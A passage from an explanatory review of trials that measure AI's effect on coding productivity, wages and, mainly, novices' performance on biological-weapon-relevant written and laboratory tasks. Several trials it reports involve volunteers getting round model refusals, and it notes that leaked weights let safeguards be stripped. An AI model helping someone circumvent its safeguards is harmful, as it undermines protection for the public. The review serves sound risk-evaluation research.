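| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

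For the same people and tools, a study would report a gain of 180% if it counted commits and 30% if it counted releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that AI doesn't do as well, such as checking changes and deciding when a product is ready. In their account, people do this work no faster than before, so the extra code has to wait. They also found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces had grown, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not. The apps may have been poor, or good ones may take longer to find an audience, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

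The increase in pull requests was much larger on GitHub (2.5 times) than at He's company (1.46 times). The developers, tools and comparisons all differ. Comparing people with colleagues in the same month leaves out any benefit of AI that reached everyone. Comparing them with people from a year earlier includes that benefit, but also every other change over the year. Output per developer at He's company was 2.09 times what it had been about a year earlier, which is closer to the GitHub figure. Both kinds of comparison are imperfect, and the true effect could well lie between their results.

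Some estimates have no comparison group at all. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this implied about researchers' overall productivity. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, and

U = M^β,

where U is the increase in a researcher's output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8.

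The answer depends on whether the new code is worth as much per line as the old. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for this reduces the growth in code from 8 times to 4.4. Kwa then estimated a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Kwa's overall guess was a gain of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagreed. The GitHub results are a reason for caution, since lines of code grew far more there than finished software did. The calculation also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at Anthropic after 2024, such as whom it hired or how hard its staff worked.

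### Encouragement without an order

The company in He's study both paid for AI and pressed people to use it, so its records can't be used to separate the two effects. Danish employers' approaches varied more. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. They asked whether employers encouraged people to use chatbots, provided one, or offered training.

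Where employers did not provide a chatbot, offer training or encourage use, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work. The share was 57% where employers only provided a chatbot, 69% where they only offered training, and 76% where they only encouraged use. Where they did all three, it was 93%. Encouragement was also associated with more daily use and with larger reported time savings and quality improvements. A company that buys a chatbot and encourages workers to use it may therefore get quite different results from one that only buys it.

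These employers weren't assigned their policies at random, and those that encouraged AI may have been better managed in other ways. The firms' size, age and other recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations, so firms that looked alike often made different choices. But the records leave out other things that matter, such as managers' enthusiasm. The benefits are also workers' own estimates. However, encouragement probably brings in people who find chatbots less useful, which would lower the average benefit that users report, making encouragement look less effective.

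### What pencils did for wages

Labour economists faced a similar problem with office computers. In 1993, Alan Krueger examined whether computer skills raised the pay of people who used computers at work. Computer users earned more, but employers may have given computers to people who already had better-paid jobs.

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested this with three large German surveys. They found a pay gap between computer users and other workers much like the American one, but also large gaps for people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils at work, and for those who worked sitting down. Using a pencil was more likely a sign of an office job than a cause of higher pay, and the same might have been true of using a computer. Demirer and colleagues' test with non-AI coding tools uses the same idea.

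The pencil result left open the possibility that computers raised pay. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis with a later round of the German survey, from 1998–99. After adjustment for workers' backgrounds and tasks, the pay gap for pencil users was no longer distinguishable from zero. Computer users still earned about 8% more after adjustment for a long list of differences, down from about 31% before. Spitz-Oener suggested that the two groups' jobs had diverged. In 1979, people who used pencils and people who used computers had similar occupations, but by the late 1990s pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians or nurses. Pencil use was by then a poorer sign of office work, so the lack of a pencil gap is only weak evidence that computers caused the remaining 8%.

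Chatbot users also earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard found that users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used one nor been encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Danish tax records, which show each person's monthly earnings from well before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, show that the whole gap existed before the launch. With pay data from 2024 alone, researchers might have attributed the gap to chatbots. In the two years after the launch, users' earnings and recorded hours changed no differently from other people's, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%.

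Spitz-Oener had warned that following the same people over time can understate an effect on pay, because wages adjust slowly. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay even among software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is more flexible, though their estimates for single occupations are less precise. Their records stop in December 2024, before coding agents were widely used. The findings are strong evidence that chatbots didn't quickly raise their users' pay, but much weaker evidence about productivity, since an employee who finishes a report an hour sooner usually gets the same salary that month.

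## What does an internet-only group show in tests of biological knowledge and planning?

Researchers who study misuse have to run trials with volunteers, because there are no company records of how would-be attackers worked before and after they got a chatbot. In the safest trials, volunteers answer difficult biology questions or write a plan entirely on screen, and nobody handles anything dangerous. These trials usually have an internet-only control group.

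Early tests showed that chatbots sometimes gave out information relevant to biological weapons. But as OpenAI noted in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), those tests didn't show whether chatbots made such information easier to get than it already was online. Anthropic said it included internet-only groups in its own trials for a similar reason, to compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative".

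The internet-only group represents a person who wants dangerous information, has no expert to ask, and would rely on public sources if AI weren't available. It's a good stand-in only if the volunteers search about as well and for about as long as that person would.

These tests also measure only what people can write down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how AI companies report tests of dangerous capabilities, includes experts' views on uplift studies. Many of the experts doubted that on-screen tasks could represent a real threat. Trials in which novices do the laboratory work have found less clear benefits from AI.

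### Models that refused to help

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first trials, run for the research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two AI models, "LLM A" or "LLM B". The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work up to 80 hours. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

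Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall viability was √(B × O), where B is its biology score and O is its operations score. This formula penalizes a plan that is weak in one area. For example, scores of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, although their ordinary average is 5.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and those from the teams with AI averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). With only four teams in one group and eight in the other, the data are compatible with anything from AI lowering the score by about 1.2 points to raising it by about 0.8. Twelve teams are too few to firmly support Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that planning an attack was beyond what the models could assist with. Walsh (2024) argued that both this trial and OpenAI's were too limited for their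 findings to be conclusive.

A single unusual team could also affect the comparison between groups. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario it had been given, and scored lower than the other three internet-only teams. Both AI teams in that scenario scored higher than it did, but perhaps only because it did badly.

Three extra teams had AI but a different mix of skills. Two that knew little about biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25. A third, skilled at getting round AI safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all, but Mouton and colleagues found that it owed its score mostly to careful reading of academic papers. Its plan also didn't go through the experts' group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A team's makeup seems to have affected its score more than access to AI did.

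LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. LLM B refused less often, but one team sometimes had to ask four or five times to get an answer, and others spent time checking its answers. All teams had the same 80-hour limit, so dealing with refusals and checking answers left the AI teams less time to work on the plan. RAND therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

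OpenAI's trial involved more people and much less time. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people it called students, who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone had five hours to complete five tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. All but two people finished, typically in about three hours. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 changed how long the tasks took, so extra time is unlikely to explain any gain.

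Everyone, including the internet-only group, also received the same training in using language models, whereas at Procter & Gamble only the AI users got training.

GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it noted that a test of total accuracy alone would have found a significant difference. Completeness also rose, by 0.82 points among the experts and 0.41 among the students. But people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. Some of the higher score may have come from length, as with the doctors who used GPT-4.

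The trial can't show whether experts gained more than students because they knew more biology or because they used a different version of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The research version differed in other ways too. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10.

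To find out, OpenAI would have had to give both versions to the same kind of people. Anthropic did something close to this in a 2024 trial, which its *Claude 3 Model Card* summarises in a few sentences. One group had only internet search, another also had a Claude 3 model with its safeguards, and a third had a version without them. People using the version without safeguards finished sooner and showed what Anthropic believed was a minor gain in accuracy. The version with safeguards changed neither accuracy nor time.

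| Trial and participants | Safeguards | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, teams of three | On | 0.22 points lower out of 9 |
| OpenAI, students | On | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
| OpenAI, experts | Off | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | On | No change |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Off | Minor gain in accuracy, less time |

The gains were larger with the safeguards off, but only Anthropic's trial compared the two versions directly, and the card omits the size of the gain and the number of participants. The other differences in the table could be due to differences in the participants or tasks.

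If a study is meant to show what a model does as the public receives it, the model's refusals are part of the treatment. A company that wants to measure the effect of its safeguards needs to test the model with and without them and compare the results. If the model's weights (the files that define it) might leak, or the company plans to publish them, the version without safeguards is the better guide, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

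When a trial leaves a model's safeguards on, its results also depend on how hard the volunteers try to get around them. A volunteer who is refused during a five-hour session may go back to searching the internet, but an attacker with months could keep trying or switch to another model. The trial can therefore understate the risk from a model whose safeguards fail under persistent effort.

### Anthropic's later trials

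Few companies have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed a trial only for Anthropic as of July 2025.

That trial tested Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, including its extended reasoning and its Research feature, which searches for information. Nobody received guidance on how to use the tools. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed list of the steps required.

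The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. People with Claude got more of the steps right, but every plan in all three groups still contained critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to stop it from working.

This trial tested two models, so it provides more evidence about the models themselves than a comparison with the internet alone would. People with Opus 4 and people with Sonnet 4 had the same task, deadline and lack of guidance, so the 21-point difference between them is evidence that Opus 4 was more helpful. The evidence is imprecise because a couple of unusually able people could shift the average of such a small group. The Sonnet group also used an early version of that model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one.

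The 38-point gain over the control group combines the effects of the model, its Research feature and any extra hours that people chose to work within the two days. The trial also had no group with a well-organised reading list, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having the relevant material gathered and organised.

Anthropic later ran trials with more highly trained people. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2025), biologists with doctorate-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, similar experts scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

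The ratio of scores with AI to scores without it fell from about 2.5 for Opus 4 to 1.7 for Mythos Preview. But the participants and tasks also changed, and experts can do more with a search engine than novices can, so the lower ratio doesn't mean the newer model was less helpful.

### Novices with several models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of knowledge and problem-solving in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). They gave eight sets of tasks to novices, whom they defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

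Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of written questions over two months. They used AI on every other question. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the two sets of longer computer-based tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI.

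Alternating makes each person their own comparison, so the two conditions can't differ in the ability of the people tested. But someone who learns a concept from a chatbot on Monday may use it without the chatbot on Tuesday, like the customer-support agents who kept working faster when their tool broke down. That would make the effect of AI look smaller. The sample is also only ten people, however many questions they answered.

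Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After adjustment, novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and a little over 17% of the time with it, so those with AI were about three and a half times as likely to be right.

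The average hides large differences between tasks. This table shows mean scores on four of them:

| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, "Fragment" task | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

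AI helped a great deal on the first three tasks. On Long-Form Virology, the task with the longest time limit, people without AI scored slightly higher than people with it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues think the advantage of having AI disappeared because they gave everyone in both groups the key scientific paper for the task and up to two hours to study it. Participants didn't have to find the right source themselves before interpreting it. Of these trials, this one came closest to Clark's replaceability test, because both groups started with good written guidance.

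The result tentatively suggests that much of AI's benefit on such tasks may come from finding and selecting information. The trial had no group that attempted the task without the paper, so other features of the task could explain the result. Only about 15 people took part, some models refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the human participants' instructions. A trial that randomly gave the paper to half of each group would be much more convincing.

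### Were the two groups treated alike?

The AI and internet-only groups both earned $28 an hour for the written questions and $50 an hour for the computer-based tasks. Most people working on the written questions could earn no bonus for correct answers. Hourly pay doesn't reward people in either group for giving up early, but it gives them little reason to struggle with a question they can barely understand. Someone with a chatbot can make progress with little effort, while someone without one may have to read several technical articles first. A large bonus for correct answers might therefore have raised the internet-only group's scores more than the AI group's.

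The two groups also had the same time limits. Participants recorded their best answer every half hour and could stop early if they had made no real progress since the previous one. The result is therefore a total effect that includes any difference in persistence.

On the three sets of questions that had several correct options, people with AI were closer to the right answer at every half-hourly check. The first check is the most useful for judging whether time explains the gain, because few people would have given up by then and both groups had worked for about the same time. The internet-only group's scores barely improved over time on most tasks, so more time alone would probably not have closed the gap. It's harder to say what an unusually determined person would have achieved, since the volunteers who kept going weren't working for a reward.

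Zhang and colleagues describe no training in prompting or searching, but some participants already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts. This gave them an advantage in using the AI that they didn't have in using biology databases and journals. As with the consultants' lesson in prompting, it's unclear how much this experience helped, but people who had never used a chatbot might have gained less.

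The largest difference was in the number of tools. People in the AI group could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, and compare their answers. They also used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, on 37.5% of tasks. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of people used it.

Access to many models is realistic, because an attacker can use models from more than one company. But the trial measured the value of having all the models together, so the result doesn't show how much any one company's model contributed. If one model answers a question and another corrects a mistake in the answer, removing either might lower the score, and so might replacing one with a different model.

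Safeguards seem to have made less difference here than in the 2024 trials. Almost 90% of the people with AI mentioned no trouble getting past the safeguards in their notes, though they may not have recorded every refusal. Many of the tasks were also test questions about laboratory problems, which models may answer more readily than a request for help with an attack.

### Better than experts, worse than the models

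Novices with AI outscored experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison shows that novices with AI can match experts who have much less time, which is a weaker finding than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the novices had reached expert level.

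Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, another set of laboratory questions, novices with AI scored 42.2% and a model alone scored 60.5%. Novices would have scored much higher by copying the best model's answers.

The novices couldn't know, though, which model was best or when it was right. About half expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust, and 83% tried to check the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. If that relationship is causal, one sentence of advice, such as "accept the model's answer unless you find a clear error", might have raised scores more than a better model. The same advice would have been bad for the consultants whose task was designed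 so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

A risk assessment based on testing the model alone would have overstated what these novices achieved with it. But the uplift trial may understate what they could achieve after learning to use AI well, or with agents that leave less for them to do. The models were from 2025, and people who rely on stronger ones might achieve more without gaining any skill.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add most on less structured problems. But some participants found the exact questions posted online, which could also explain the difference and led the researchers to stop collecting data on this set early. The novices attempted only 18 of its questions, so this is weak evidence that people and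 models do better together.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups. People who said they were completely certain scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it. An undetected mistake matters more in a long plan than in a quiz, where it affects only one question, because it can make the rest of the plan useless. This may be why Anthropic's volunteers could score well and still have critical failures.

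### When the control group is too strong or too weak

All these results depend on what the internet-only group did. Its members might secretly use a chatbot, or see an AI-written answer at the top of their search results without looking for one. Either would make the control group too strong and the measured uplift too small. Rules that forbid resources someone outside the study could use have the opposite effect.

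Suppose that 20% of novices succeed at a task with ordinary web search and 40% succeed with AI. The true uplift is 20 points. This table, with invented figures, shows what a trial would find if something went wrong in the control group:

| What happens in the control group | Control success | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches the web as they normally would | 20% | 20 points |
| A quarter secretly use AI and benefit fully | 25% | 15 points |
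| The rules block useful search features | 15% | 25 points |
| Both problems occur | about 21% | about 19 points |

In the last row, the two errors nearly cancel out, so the trial would report almost the right figure even though its control group had some help from AI and could not search properly.

If AI helps everyone equally and everyone in the AI group uses it, secret use by a share c of the control group reduces the measured uplift to (1 − c) times the true uplift. People given AI may also ignore it, as a small share of OpenAI's volunteers did, which shrinks the measured effect too. OpenAI reasonably counted this as part of the effect of access, since real attackers might also fail to use a tool that would help them.

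OpenAI told people in the control group that it would disqualify them for using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. The experts worked at a secure site, without their phones, while a supervisor watched their screens. Few trials that last for weeks could take such strict precautions.

Zhang and colleagues logged every use of AI on their own platform but couldn't rule out its use elsewhere. They argued that people on hourly pay had little reason to cheat. The internet-only group was also right only about 5% of the time overall, so even if all of its correct answers had come from secret AI use, removing them would have raised the uplift by only about 5 percentage points.

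This conflicts with the advice to pay people for results. McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses for reaching milestones, because the people who cause concern are likely to be highly motivated. But they warn that bonuses give the control group a reason to break the rules. A trial that pays for success therefore needs closer monitoring, for instance with computers that record what volunteers use.

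AI in search results is harder to keep out, because people can see it without breaking any rule. Zhang and colleagues told the internet-only group to use Google's "Web" tab, which hides the AI summaries. The tab also hides some other features that help people find answers quickly, and it doesn't remove web pages written with AI. McCaslin and colleagues mention trials that aim for an internet like that of 2023, but volunteers in later years can't easily search one.

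A study's rules can also weaken the comparison. RAND's teams had to use sources in English, and couldn't use printed material or the dark web. These limits applied to every team, but they may have hurt the internet-only teams more, because a model may already have been trained on books and on text in other languages. If so, the comparison would overstate how much AI helps someone who can use those sources directly.

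Volunteers may also search badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one participant without AI wrote that the available sources were "far too complex for me to understand" and that a language model could have simplified the terms. Another watched an entire video course to learn about one piece of software. A short lesson on finding review articles, or a glossary, might have helped both. No group received either, so the trial can't show how much of the uplift would have remained with that help.

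McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving any AI training to both groups, as OpenAI did, in case the training "leaks" knowledge of the subject. But that doesn't fix poor searching, because a lesson about chatbots doesn't teach anyone to use a scientific database.

Whether AI summaries in search results count as contamination depends on the trial's purpose. To estimate how much AI as a whole adds to the danger, researchers have to block the summaries. But a company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know what it would add for people who can already see them. Blocking the summaries makes the control group too weak for that decision, because the new model's measured effect then includes help that search engines already provide.

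## Why did chatbot access not clearly help novices in the laboratory?

The volunteers in those written tests did not have to measure liquids or keep cells alive. In the largest trial in which novices did the laboratory work themselves, chatbots made no clear difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of people with AI models and the internet completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of people with only the internet.

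In many workplace studies, extra training or time may have made AI look more useful than it was. In the laboratory, the way novices use a model could instead make it look less capable than it is. A novice who asks a vague question may fail with a model that would have given a better-informed user the right answer.

### Eight weeks with minimal instructions

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet.

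Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which represents the main stages of building a virus from its genetic code. The main outcome was whether a person succeeded at all three.

The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a procedure, work out which equipment they needed, and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. But Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project, so even someone who succeeded at every task might not have managed the same work alone.

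People in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including models released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals probably hindered people less than in RAND's trial.

### How alike were the two groups?

Before random assignment, all participants took the same four-hour course in using language models. It covered writing prompts, using images and documents, and dealing with false answers, but used no examples from the study's tasks. Training therefore can't explain a difference between the groups, whereas it could in the Procter & Gamble study.

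Both groups also had the same amount of time. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, and people attended 37 sessions on average. The rules forbade studying at home and allowed people to use the internet and AI for the study only during these sessions. In questionnaires, the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. The result is closer to the model contribution than to the total effect, because someone who could use a chatbot at home might have put in many extra evenings. It applies to people whose only guidance is what they can find themselves.

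The internet-only group could use search engines, scientific papers, textbooks and YouTube, but Active Site blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search results. Participants in both groups could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they couldn't ask anyone for help by email or message. These limits on asking for help probably hindered the internet-only group more, since asking questions on a forum is one of the closest substitutes for a chatbot that answers follow-up questions. If so, the limits made AI look more useful than it would be to someone who could ask for advice online.

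The internet-only group seems to have made little use of AI. In an exit survey, 4 of its 76 members admitted using it, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Even if all four had benefited as much as the AI group, the measured uplift would have been only about a twentieth smaller. Others may have hidden their use, but only a great deal of hidden use could have concealed a large effect.

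The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. After the trial, the researchers lowered the standard for producing the virus because they had given participants too little material to meet the original standard. They didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either.

### What the result rules out

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, with a rate of 7.8%. A *null result* like this one means that the researchers did not find a statistically significant difference, but one may still exist. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects remain plausible.

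The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This rules out the 15-point gain that biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted, from 12% with the internet to 27% with AI. It also rules out the gain of about 22 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%, that the researchers had planned the trial around.

The same result looks much less conclusive as a ratio. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Few people succeeded, so even a small change in percentage points would be a large proportional change. For example, a rise from 5% to 12% is only 7 points but more than doubles the rate.

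The trial had so few successes that it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success even if AI had produced one. Hong and colleagues calculated that its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, was only 36% for a doubling, which would have raised the success rate from the internet-only group's 6.6% to about 12%. For a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, the power was 73%.

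The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. This table combines success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, with ratios from the full paper.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
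| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), in a one-sided test that was not corrected for the number of tasks tested.

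The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions: 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. But attendance came after random assignment, so this comparison risks the same bias as the one in the Colorado judge experiment. The bias is probably small, because the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 with AI and 12 without).

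Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. If 20% of novices could complete a task using the internet, about 28% would do so with AI, though anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Still, even the top of the interval is below the roughly 3.5-fold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on written and computer-based tasks.

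The share of people who reached a stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked within the tasks. That count overstates the evidence, because everyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead in a task tends to carry through the rest. When the researchers used only the furthest stage each person reached, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. AI therefore probably helped novices get further, although it didn't clearly help them finish.

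DNA assembly limited the main result the most. Only 12 people in the AI group succeeded at it, so at most 12 could complete the core sequence, no matter how much AI helped with growing cells.

### What ten people can show

The results of an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States seemed more favorable to AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a routine job that takes about three days. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five had only the internet.

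During preparations for this pilot, a video and voice assistant confused people about the equipment. The ten participants in the pilot used text instead, which seemed to solve the problem. But some found o1's answers so long that reading them slowed down the work.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had completed them. A final laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

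If AI made no difference, there would still be about a 25% chance of the AI group leading by at least as much as it did on the first attempt, and a 50% chance of it leading by at least as much as it did after two attempts. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more would have been hard to attribute to chance.

Experts also helped people in both groups when they got stuck. This kept the groups equal, but it may have hidden some of the uplift, because a brief hint from an expert can replace a chatbot's answer. Partly for this reason, the researchers couldn't be sure how hard the task was, though they thought it was too easy for the control group. If nearly everyone succeeds without AI, there is little room to measure a benefit. Active Site's core sequence had the opposite problem, since nearly everyone failed.

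The pilot's researchers argue that studies of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead describe in detail how people work with AI. Detailed observation is a good way to learn where people get stuck and why, but it can't replace a comparison with people who have no AI.

### Did the novices lack hands-on skill?

The weak result in Active Site's trial has three main explanations: novices lacked practical skill, used the chatbots poorly, or got wrong advice. These have different implications for security. *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026) quotes biosecurity researchers who argue that if the need for practical skill is an insurmountable barrier, defenders should worry more about insiders and about AI agents that order work from commercial laboratories. If bad advice was the problem, novices should do better as models improve.

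Biologists use the term *tacit knowledge* for know-how that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A novice who lacks it might fail even with perfect written instructions. In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as helpful most often, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey this kind of skill better than text.

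The survey is weaker evidence against chatbots than it seems. People in the AI group used AI models more than any single website, but they divided their time among several models, so comparing YouTube with each model separately understates how helpful they found AI as a whole. Since both groups could watch the videos, the trial measured what chatbots added to the videos. In Clark's terms, the control group already had a good medium for demonstrations, so chatbots had less to contribute.

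The results for growing cells also count against this explanation. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. AI also helped most clearly on this task. Far more people failed at assembling DNA, which begins with choices they could make on a screen.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for protection would be unwise. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Their view deserves attention, but it is expert judgement rather than a measurement of what novices can do.

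### Did they use the chatbots poorly?

Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, cautions in an essay for METR that such trials measure the combined effect of what a model can do and how well participants can use it. A novice might not know how to ask for a correct answer that the model could give. Outside developers could also take months to build tools that make a new model easier to use.

Some people in the AI group clearly made little use of the models. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, models generated between almost no text and 1.4 million tokens, or roughly a million words, for each person. The four-hour course had covered the models' features, but not how to apply them to the laboratory work.

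Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were more likely to succeed at growing cells. One might expect heavier users to do better if poor use were the main problem, but this result doesn't rule out that explanation. People chose how much to use AI, and those who ran into trouble probably asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

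Righetti says it isn't yet known whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Righetti thinks they were right to do so.

The result also dated quickly, because four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so no company could repeat it for every release. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model.

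Over the eight weeks, participants with AI access became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Either poor use of the AI or poor answers from it could explain the first group's disappointment.

### Did the models give wrong advice?

Hong and colleagues noticed that models often made mistakes when people asked for help with assembling DNA. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, examined this more closely using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. A good enough model could make these choices on its own, given the right information.

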